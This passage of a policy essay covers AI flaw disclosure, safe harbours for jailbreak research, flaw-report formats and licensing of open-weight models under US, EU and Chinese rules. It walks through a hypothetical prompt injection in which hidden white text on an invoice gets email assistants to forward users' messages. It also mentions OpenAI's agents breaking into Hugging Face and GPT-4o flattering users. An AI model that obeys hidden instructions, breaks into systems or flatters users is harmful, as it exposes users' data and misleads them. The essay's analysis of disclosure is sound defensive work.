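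More access also doesn't solve the problem of interpreting test results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from the results about a model outside the specific settings of the test. By late November the companies had negotiated access and begun work, but OpenAI's assessors had yet to report.

### The obstacles for everyone else

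Most people who might find a flaw will never work inside an AI company. They have only an ordinary account, and the terms of service may forbid the tests they need to run. Longpre and colleagues found that in 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and other companies prohibited much of the work that had already exposed flaws, including jailbreaks. Companies write these terms to deter criminals, but a researcher who tests a model's safeguards by trying to make it produce hate speech also breaks them.

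The usual penalty is a ban. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. An artist who investigated whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted work lost his account several times without warning or explanation. Since Midjourney gave no refunds, repeated bans could cost hundreds of dollars. A ban also ends a researcher's other work on that service, so people have a reason to choose mild attacks over dangerous ones, or to share what they find only with friends.

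Researchers often chose Meta's Llama models partly because they could run them on their own computers, so no company could cut off their access by closing an account. But under Llama 2's licence, anyone who brought the model's outputs into an intellectual property lawsuit lost the right to use it.

Two US laws add to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who gains access to a computer without authorisation, and a jailbreak might count as that. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The lawsuits and threats that Longpre and colleagues cite mostly concern ordinary computer security. Their nearest example from AI is OpenAI's allegation, in response to a copyright suit by the New York Times, that the newspaper had hacked its product to obtain evidence. The threat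 to AI researchers therefore rested more on fear than on decided cases, but fear alone may deter a researcher without a legal department.

### The proposal for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who test a system in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules, and to waive any terms of service that forbid the research. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to ban these researchers, to offer a transparent appeal, and to restore accounts closed by mistake. In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules cover, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

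The company must not be the only judge of whether someone acted in good faith, because it could then withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. In 2024, both Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide this themselves.

Criminals might claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection depends on how someone behaved, which a court can examine afterwards. A person who sold a jailbreak or used it on a victim would have broken the rules and would not be protected. This answer works well for the legal promise, but the technical promise is harder to keep because the company has to decide whether to block an account while the requests are coming in, when a careful researcher and a careful criminal may look alike.

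They suggest two ways round this. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers beforehand, give them access through keys that identify the institution, and answer for any misuse. Or companies could ban first and review appeals afterwards, preferably with an independent reviewer. The second approach requires a lot of staff. If one in 10,000 of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 had belonged to a researcher, that would be 1,140 legitimate appeals, mixed in with appeals from everyone else who wanted an account back.

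A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution. This matters most for image models, because making some kinds of image is a crime even for a tester. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but its definition covers security flaws and doesn't mention bias or harmful advice.

Researchers also petitioned the US Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201 for people who study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024, on the Office's recommendation. The Office accepted that the research was valuable, but concluded that the obstacles researchers had described came mainly from companies' control over their own services, not from Section 1201. The refusal didn't establish that jailbreaking for research is lawful, but it implied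 that an exemption wouldn't have stopped companies from banning researchers' accounts, which makes the companies' own promises more important.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the scope remained somewhat unclear. Anthropic expanded its bug bounty to model safety in August 2024. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *FLARE-AI* that Google's bounty programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends reports of harmful content elsewhere. They still call safe harbours for good-faith researchers essential, and say the reporting of AI flaws is decades behind that of software vulnerabilities.

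### What an AI flaw report needs

A researcher who has permission to test still has to find out where to report flaws. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting channels run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

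An earlier paper from many of the same researchers, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), called for standard reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to distribute reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI, an attempt to build the first and last of these, is a free online form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It can send one report to several developers, agencies and databases. Longpre and colleagues designed it with feedback from 49 experts, but had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

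They and Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose overlapping contents for a report:

| Item | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|
| Model, version, and whether the tester used a website, an API or another company's product | The same model can behave differently in each, and the service may change before anyone checks |
| Sample inputs with the outputs they produced | The developer can repeat the test and later add it to its own |
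| Whether the error is isolated or systematic | Every model makes some mistakes |
| Which stated purpose or policy the behaviour violates | The developer and the finder may disagree about whether it is a flaw |
| Whether it has already hurt anyone, and whether someone could exploit it | These determine urgency and who else should know |
| Other systems affected | One developer rarely warns its competitors |
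| Whether the finder has published or plans to | Public knowledge shortens the time for repair |

Child sexual abuse material is an exception. Possessing it, even as evidence, can be a crime, so FLARE-AI asks about it first and directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

The two proposals differ on what counts as a flaw. Longpre and colleagues include any behaviour that violates a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits that the developer has set out in the model card, a document describing the model. Their definition makes disputes easier to settle, but it rewards vagueness, because a developer that promises nothing in its model card has almost no reportable flaws. Cattell and colleagues call the card of the French company Mistral sparse and incomplete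 for this purpose. They try to fix this with a "common use" clause, which makes flaws in a task reportable once enough people use the model for it, even if the developer never intended that use.

Under their process, the developer first checks whether the samples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour is within scope. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can also examine confidential data that the developer doesn't want to show the finder. Software flaw reporting has similar appeals, but they matter more here because an outsider often can't prove a statistical claim alone. For example, a tester could get ten biased answers from a biased model, or by keeping only the worst ten of many.

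Both groups start from the 90 days that software researchers commonly allow between reporting a flaw and publishing it. Nasr and colleagues waited that long before publishing their finding that ChatGPT could repeat its training data.

### One flaw, from discovery to publication

Suppose a university researcher finds that an invoice can trick AI assistants that read email. The invoice contains an instruction, hidden as white text on a white background, to forward the user's latest message to a stranger. She sends 200 of these invoices to her own test accounts on each of three closed services. Company A's assistant forwards the message 62 times (31%), company B's 40 times (20%) and company C's 18 times (9%). None of them forwards anything when she sends 200 ordinary invoices.

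1. **Day 0: report.** She records the versions, dates, invoices and results. The flaw has harmed nobody yet, but a criminal could exploit it. She sends one report to all three companies and to CERT, a US centre that coordinates software disclosures, and adds that she plans to publish on day 90.
2. **Days 1–10: checking.** Companies A and C reproduce the flaw. Company B rejects the report because its model card never mentions email.
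3. **Days 10–35: appeal.** The panel finds that many of B's customers use the model to read email, so the common-use clause applies. B has to treat the flaw as valid.
4. **Days 10–80: repair.** Company A adds a filter, and the researcher tests it with 200 new invoices. Four still work, or 2%. B and C retrain their models, and C isn't finished by the deadline.
5. **Day 90: publication.** She publishes the flaw, the results before and after repair, and the fact that C's customers are still exposed.

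Company A's repair cut the success rate from 31% to 2%, but the flaw is not fully fixed, because an attacker can send many invoices. If each has an independent 2% chance, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. Unlike a software patch, which usually removes the bug, this repair only increases the number of attempts an attacker is likely to need. The published report should therefore give the remaining success rate, and company A should repeat the test on every new version. Cattell and colleagues recommend this because a flaw that disappears from one version of a model can return in the next.

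All three companies need to agree on one date for disclosure. If A had announced its repair on day 30, attackers would have learned of a method that still worked on B and C. But waiting for the slowest company leaves all their customers uninformed for longer, so a coordinator such as CERT needs the authority to refuse repeated extensions. Withholding the exact wording of the hidden sentence would protect C's customers only briefly, because anyone who knows the trick could write another.

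### When the model has hundreds of modified copies

Now suppose the same invoice works on model D, an open-weight model, and that a sharing site hosts 400 versions that other people have fine-tuned. Company D should receive the report first, because it knows the model best and can publish corrected weights. It needs a working channel for such reports. Longpre and colleagues surveyed the channels of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models, and Moonshot had not replied to Mindgard's report by the time CBS News wrote about it.

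Company D can't repair the other 400 versions. Their makers would have to fine-tune the corrected weights again or find another fix, and some will have lost interest. Fine-tuning may have removed the flaw from some versions, so someone has to test them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a flaw in one popular base model can cause many products to fail together. It also describes techniques for identifying a version's base model, even if its maker doesn't mention it, and a searchable map of public models that could be used to find people to warn.

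Warning so many recipients privately is difficult because if 400 strangers receive the details, one of them will probably leak or misuse them. It would be better for Company D to warn people in stages. It could first tell the few hosting companies that run the model for most of its users, since they can add a filter to their services without waiting for new weights. It could then tell the makers of the most downloaded versions, and everybody else would learn at publication. If the hosts served 80% of users, this would protect most people before the flaw became public. The other 20% would learn of it at the same time as attackers, and some might never hear of it.

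Users would need to hear about a flaw from whoever supplied their copy. The sharing site can put a warning on the page of each affected version and notify people who follow it, but it can't reach someone who copied the file from a friend. If a company built the model into an accounting program, only that company knows who its customers are.

The law gives these people few clear duties. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, someone who changes a model significantly enough becomes its provider and takes on a provider's obligations, but light fine-tuning may not reach that threshold. The framework treats responsibility as unsettled when people modify an open model for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues add that a model may pass between many people in several countries, which makes it harder to tell who introduced a problem. An open model with a flaw like this one needs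 a named coordinator more than a closed model does, because no single company can complete the repair.

### Developers who choose their examiners

All the arrangements for deeper access to closed models leave the developer a say in who examines them. Critics object that this shapes the findings even without censorship. A company can pick evaluators whose methods suit it, give them narrow questions, and not invite them back. Evaluators know this, and may soften a conclusion to keep their access. Longpre and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2024, when they compared AI evaluation to auditing, where auditors chosen by the companies they audit have known conflicts of interest. The conflict is easy to see when Anthropic pays Accenture, but an unpaid evaluator who depends on the company for access has one too.

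Defenders of the arrangements can point to what the evaluators have published. METR, with Redwood Research, documented how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which reflected badly on OpenAI. The terms for Apollo and METR also let them publish unfavourable findings, and Apollo may tell readers how redactions limit its conclusions. An outsider not chosen by the company would be more independent, but would not see training data or meet employees. Even thezvi, who argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, calls the four organisations good picks and welcomes the programme.

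The reply is a good reason to keep the arrangements, but it doesn't resolve the objection about selection. Readers can see which parts of a report the company blacked out, but not which questions it didn't let evaluators ask or which evaluators it didn't invite. Publishing the full agreements, including refused requests for access, would reveal some of this.

Letting someone other than the company choose the evaluators would address the problem more directly. The 2024 proposal to have universities and non-profits approve researchers could extend to embedded evaluators, with money from a common fund so that no company pays its own evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is partly who will pay for such work. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. Anthropic would not pay these evaluators,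 but it would still decide whom to admit. Ordinary customers who test a model under a safe harbour don't need an invitation, so they can at least check behaviour that the invited evaluators were never asked about.

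## What changes when a release needs a licence

Developers of closed models choose who examines them, and most developers also judge for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Under a licensing law, a government would make that judgment and so decide whether people get the model at all. Software companies also use the word "licence" for the conditions they attach to their own products. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is of this private kind, and sets out what people who already have the model may do with it.

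### What licence terms require

Responsible-use licences were an early attempt to prevent misuse through private terms. The developers of BLOOM and Stable Diffusion both adopted one in 2022. Users may copy and change these models, but they must not use them for certain purposes, such as exploiting children, and must pass the same bans on to anyone who receives a modified version. Other developers' terms have different aims:

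| Licence | Harmful uses it bans | Conditions for large companies | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible-use licences | A list, including harm to children and deliberate disinformation | None | Modified versions must carry the same bans |
| Meta's Llama licence | A list, including military use | A separate agreement above 700 million monthly users | Limits on training competing models and on where people may use Llama |
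| Kimi K3 licence | None among its main terms | A separate agreement for some hosting businesses, and a duty to display the model's name | None for companies that use K3 only internally |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | None | None | Attribution, and loss of rights for users who bring certain lawsuits |

Moonshot's terms protect its income and its name. The Indian Express reports that the separate agreement applies to businesses that give customers real control over the model's inputs, settings or training data. A company that only builds K3 into one feature of its product doesn't need the agreement. But if that product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month, it must prominently display "Kimi K3".

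The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, released OpenMDW 1.1 in May 2026 to simplify licence terms for AI models. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains that a published model can include weights, data, code and documents, each with a different legal status. OpenMDW covers all of them in one licence, which grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. A user who sues over a claim that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses those rights. A novelist who thought a developer had trained a model on her books would therefore have to stop using the model if she sued.

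### Whether use restrictions stop misuse

A licence's ban on misuse works only if somebody can enforce it. Copyright would be the strongest way to enforce it, because it binds everyone who copies a work, including people who never agreed to any terms. But copyright may not cover model weights, since no person wrote them. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that weights are "basically data".

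Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract law, and a contract generally binds only the people who accepted it. Someone who gets the file from a friend may not have done so. The developer would also have to identify the user, find a court with authority over them and show how much money it lost from the breach. If a fraudster in another country uses Llama to write phishing emails, Meta may have no financial loss to show, because the money was taken from the victims.

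Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that these terms are of doubtful legal force. They found that users regularly broke the terms, and that some accounts were suspended, but that no model developer had tried to enforce the terms by seeking money or a court order. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite Llama, which was allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms prohibited such use.

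Licence terms work better on companies that want a good relationship with the developer and have lawyers who read contracts. A large cloud provider will probably sign Moonshot's agreement rather than risk a lawsuit and bad publicity. People who intend serious harm are therefore the least likely to obey a ban on harmful use. The terms can still give a model-sharing site a reason to take down a model built for abuse, even if no court ever considers them.

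Licence terms can also deter people from looking for flaws. Henderson and Lemley worry that restrictive terms discourage good-faith research and competition, and they would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute can bind everyone in a country and authorise the police to investigate. It would still be hard to enforce against someone running a model privately, but enforcement wouldn't depend on Meta's willingness to sue.

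Stable Diffusion's original licence included a condition that users make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. In principle this would help corrections reach people who had already downloaded it, but the developer had no practical way to check who had complied, and an attacker would have ignored the condition.

### Permission to develop, release, export or use

A government can require permission at four points, and each catches different dangers.

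| Permission to | What the government decides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Whether a company may train a model above some size or capability | Dangerous abilities that appear in smaller models |
| Release | Whether people outside the company may have access, and of what kind | Accidents and attacks during internal use |
| Export | Whether weights, or access to a service, may go abroad | Misuse by people inside the country |
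| Use | Whether a particular person or organisation may run the model, or use it for a sensitive task | Private use of downloaded weights |

When agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was still testing the most capable of their models internally, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it. A development licence could have required stronger isolation for such tests. But an official approving a training run has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, and its abilities may surprise everyone.

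A licence to use a model is most practical when the model runs on a hosted service, because the operator can check a customer's permission as it checks a credit card. If users download the weights, the state could ask large cloud companies to check licences, but it would have no such intermediary for a model small enough to run on a laptop.

Export licences serve foreign policy as well as safety, so officials can grant or refuse them for reasons that have little to do with flaws in a model. In June 2026 the US used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models that were already in use. It could do this because Anthropic still held the weights.

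### The case for requiring permission

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an influential case for regulating the most capable models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They saw three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once people have access, and the abilities spread as others copy or reproduce the model. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some means of making companies comply. The means they considered included licensing and giving a supervisory authority power to enforce the standards.

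One proposed set of standards would require a developer to assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, base the release decision on the results, and keep watching for new information afterwards. The law could require any of these steps without a licence. A licence adds a check before release, so that a company under pressure from a rival can't release its model before disputes about the tests are settled.

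In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a legislative framework centred on licensing. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The framework also proposed legal liability for harm.

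These proposals address the problem of developers choosing their own testers. A licensing body could decide who tests a model, for how long and with what access. Outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a regulator could require two months and access to the training data. The developer also couldn't punish a critical tester by leaving it out next time. These benefits depend on the regulator having competent staff or being able to hire them.

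### Why open weights need an earlier decision

A regulator can license a closed model for release to a few thousand users, watch what happens and widen the permission later. If a serious flaw appears, the regulator can revoke the licence and the developer can switch the model off. But if the developer has already published the weights, revoking the licence only prevents new releases by that developer, and existing copies will still work.

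Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model will prove dangerous, and that a dangerous model does $10 million of harm a month. If the regulator revokes a closed model's licence after three months, the expected harm is 10% of $30 million, or $3 million. If people go on using an open model for two years, the expected harm is 10% of $240 million, or $24 million. To limit the expected harm of an open release to $3 million, the regulator would have to require a chance of danger of 1.25%, one eighth as high.

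The figures are invented and exclude the benefits of both kinds of release. They are also based on the assumption that revocation ends the harm, although users may simply move to another model. But they show why a regulator could reasonably license a model as a service and refuse to let the same developer publish its weights. They also support the view of Concordia AI and Z.AI that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks.

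A late ban could still have some effect. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. US law can reach these companies, so he says a ban would push a dangerous model into the same underground market as stolen credit cards, and ordinary businesses would stop using it. He compares this with gun control, which he thinks improves safety even though some criminals stay armed.

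The comparison works best for models as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run without renting chips, and less well for the image models that offenders already keep on their own machines. Even with a large model, legitimate users and researchers looking for its flaws would be the first to give it up, while a foreign intelligence service could keep using its copy. MacCarthy accepts that facilities outside US jurisdiction are the real gap and proposes cooperating with China to close it.

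### Whether developers would report flaws

A licence requirement gives a developer a reason to find flaws before applying, because a flaw discovered during the official tests could delay the release. After approval, the developer can have a reason to avoid finding flaws, because it may lose permission to sell the model if it reports a new one to the regulator.

Suppose a suspension would cost the developer $200 million. If reporting a serious flaw leads to suspension half the time, a report costs $100 million on average. If the regulator discovers one in five concealed flaws and always suspends the developer responsible, concealment costs $40 million on average, plus a fifth of any fine. The fine would have to exceed $300 million for reporting to cost less than concealment. But if the regulator suspended only one in ten of the developers who reported promptly, a report would cost $20 million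 on average, which is less than concealment even without a fine.

Leniency therefore matters as much as punishment. Aviation has used it for decades. A US pilot who promptly reports an unintentional breach of the rules to a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty. An AI regulator could promise similar treatment for a flaw that a developer reports quickly and repairs, while keeping the power to suspend a model that is doing harm. The regulator would give up less by making this promise for open weights, because suspending the developer would not protect anyone who already had a copy.

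A licence requirement would also give companies more reason to reject an outside researcher's report, ban her account or threaten to sue, because the report might put the licence at risk and cost the company months of sales. A licensing law would therefore need to make a safe harbour for researchers a condition of the licence and let them report directly to the regulator.

Governments can require developers to report problems without licensing releases. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House in June 2026, would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Another bill, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would support voluntary reports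 of flaws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Neither bill would make a report a step towards losing a licence, so developers would have less to fear from reporting honestly.

Outsiders would have less to examine if licensing kept weights private. CrowdStrike, for example, could test DeepSeek's R1 without its filters because it could download the model. A regulator that refuses permission to publish weights can compensate by requiring deep access for independent researchers, but it has to write that into the licence.

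### Small developers and foreign releases

Most of the cost of a licence application doesn't depend on a company's size. If tests, documents and lawyers cost $5 million, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1% of its revenue, while one with $10 million spends 50%. Investors may also hesitate to fund a small company whose product might never get a licence. Licensing could leave the market to the large companies it was meant to regulate, and reduce the variety of people who build and examine models.

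Legislators usually handle this with thresholds. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, the basis for its later draft bill, applies to developers of very large models only if they have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

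Revenue is a poor guide to the danger of a published model, because a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from them, however capable they are. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover an operator offering such a system to others only if the operator had also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, that test would exclude a new model in its first year, when nobody yet knows its flaws.

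Thresholds based on computing or capability avoid this problem but create others. A computing threshold measures how much computing a developer used, and later developers may reach the same capability with less. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but officials need tests that developers can't easily game and must update them as models improve.

A US licence would also leave foreign developers free to publish unless it controlled access to the US market. If the US government had refused permission for an American equivalent of K3, Moonshot could still have released K3 from Beijing. MacCarthy would require every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with US safety protocols to gain access to that market. This would put pressure on Moonshot's customers and hosting partners in the US, but not on anyone who downloads the weights elsewhere.

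China has more direct power over Moonshot and its rivals. In October 2026 it proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure and restricting some of the most advanced models. The next month, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had announced a new flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

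The timing suggests that a proposed licence can change releases before it becomes law, though the companies had other reasons to be careful. CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Tencent's chief AI scientist said publicly that models were close to being able to do real harm. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cybersecurity material from training is a good compromise but can't eliminate the risk. The new models' performance in cyber defence and ordinary programming will show whether the companies' caution made them less useful.

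### The case against licensing

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined four popular proposals for regulating AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They found two recurring weaknesses. A rule may not address the harm that motivated it, and it may advance one public value at the expense of another. They also doubted that governments had the technical methods and institutions to carry out many of the proposals.

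A licence for open weights could fail to address the harm that prompted it, or make that harm worse. If legislators are worried about AI-generated sexual images, a licence for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not cover the small image models that offenders use. If they are worried about a few companies controlling AI, a strict licence could increase that concentration. Requiring every developer to be able to shut its model down would help with safety, but it would rule out open weights and whatever competition and outside scrutiny they provide.

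Regulators would also have to decide which test results are good enough for a licence. Researchers can measure whether a model answers questions about viruses, but it is much harder to tell how much it would help a real attacker. Officials may be too strict, because they will be blamed if a model they approve causes a disaster, while few people will notice the benefits lost when they refuse a harmless one. But companies that depend on officials' goodwill will lobby constantly, which may make officials too lenient towards large firms.

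These objections don't apply equally to every scheme. A licence limited to biological abilities, with a published test and a deadline for the decision, would leave officials much less discretion than a general judgment about whether a model is safe. Guha and colleagues wanted policymakers to be clear about a rule's objective and feasibility before adopting it, which is a reason to design a licence narrowly as well as a reason to hesitate. The objections do not remove the case for deciding early about open weights.

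### Drug approval as a test

Supporters of licensing often point to medicines, which companies can't sell in the US without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (JAMA, 2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues studied how many safety problems turn up after approval. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years.

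New safety problems affected 71 of the drugs studied, or 32%. The researchers counted 123 events: three withdrawals from the market, 61 label warnings of the FDA's most prominent kind, and 59 other safety announcements. For half of the affected drugs, the first event came more than 4.2 years after approval. Drugs approved through a faster route that relied on indirect evidence of benefit had more events, as did drugs the FDA approved close to a deadline.

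Clinical trials miss problems partly because they include too few people. If a side effect affects one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 patients has about an 18% chance of including at least one case. Once a million people take the drug, about 200 will have the side effect. Rare flaws in AI models are hard to find before release for the same reason, so models would still need testing after release even if the licence were demanding.

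The study counted problems only in drugs that the FDA approved. It didn't count the dangerous ones that the FDA rejected or that companies abandoned because they knew the drugs would have to pass review, so it doesn't show that approval fails. A label warning also doesn't mean that the approval was a mistake, since many drugs are worth taking despite serious risks.

The way the FDA corrects its decisions fits closed models better than open ones. Of the 123 events, 120 were warnings and three were withdrawals. Warnings help because doctors and patients both want to avoid the harm. A warning that an AI assistant follows hidden instructions would help its users in the same way, but a warning about a jailbreak also helps people who want to use the jailbreak. In the three withdrawals, the manufacturer could stop supplying the drug and it eventually ran out, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's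 weights can keep making more.

AI models also change much faster than drugs. If a flaw took 4.2 years to appear, the developer would probably have lost interest in the model by then, though downloaded copies might still exist. But millions of people can test a new model within days, as they did when GPT-4o began to flatter them. A regulator could therefore approve a closed release first, then decide whether to allow release of the weights after several months of wide use.

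### The law and the main proposals in December 2026

If the government does nothing, a developer that needs a licence has to keep waiting, while a developer subject only to a power to block can release its model. An official or a judge can still intervene later, but that may be too late if the weights are already public. A testing duty lets the developer decide whether to release, provided it does the tests. Many of the measures that journalists describe as AI approval are powers to block or testing duties.

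| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What kind of rule it is | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Testing and reporting duties, with a power to restrict or withdraw a model | Fewer duties for some open models, but not the most capable |
| FRONTIER Act | In a US House committee, under revision | Audit and reporting duties, with an emergency power to block | An order could prevent publication but not recall copies |
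| US Senate draft | No published text | Duty of care and a power to block | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Privately circulated draft | Testing duties, with a court-ordered block | Hard to use against harms that build up slowly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a US House committee | Duty to keep a shutdown ability, with a power to order its use | Nobody can shut down private copies |
| US safety review | In operation | Voluntary | Reportedly excluded |
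| China's rules on AI services | In force since 2023 | Assessment and registration of many public services, close to a licence | They apply to a public service whether its model is open or closed |
| China's draft export controls | Proposal, with temporary registration in force | True export licence, and a ban for some tools | Possible automatic approval, and an exemption for technology already public |

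#### The European Union

The EU AI Act doesn't require developers to get a licence before releasing a general-purpose model. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a licence doesn't count as free and open-source if it requires large users to get separate permission, so the Llama and Kimi K3 licences would probably both fail.

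The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though recalling published weights would mostly mean asking platforms to remove them. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that open models are hard to monitor after release, and so places more emphasis on safeguards, documentation and warnings beforehand.

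#### The United States

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the release of frontier models, the most capable ones. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, came closest to a complete system. It would require large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and report incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire outside verifiers. The bill would license only these verifiers.

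The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power reaches further than a release licence because it also covers models that stay inside the company. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan instead began rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. Her version would override only weaker state laws, while the original would have overridden stricter ones too. By late November she had published a summary of her version but not its text.

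Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could block some releases and the company could appeal to a federal court. The senators had not agreed how much power to give the government or who would run the tests. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

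Under Anthropic's draft bill, a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that only the Commerce Department could request the block, and only a federal judge in Washington could order it. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

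A judge's involvement protects developers from arbitrary orders, a protection Anthropic had reason to want after the June restrictions. But the word "imminent" suits a service that officials can suspend as danger approaches. With open weights, the last chance to prevent a harm may come a year before it occurs, when a judge might not call it imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

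The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day. Companies hosting an open-weight model could comply on their own services, but private copies could keep running. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed only two days before the bill was introduced.

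The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further by barring the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. This is a moratorium rather than a licence, although the agency might later issue licences. As of 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus about which ideas could become law. Democrats will control both houses from January, but the bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them, and President Trump opposes measures that might slow the industry.

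The administration runs a safety review for new models that MacCarthy calls voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses may face export controls or some other intervention. The review apparently excludes open-weight models, so Meta could submit its closed Muse Spark 1.1 but publish the weights of a later version without review. An early decision matters most for open-weight releases, and the administration could review them without banning them, as MacCarthy recommends.

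#### China

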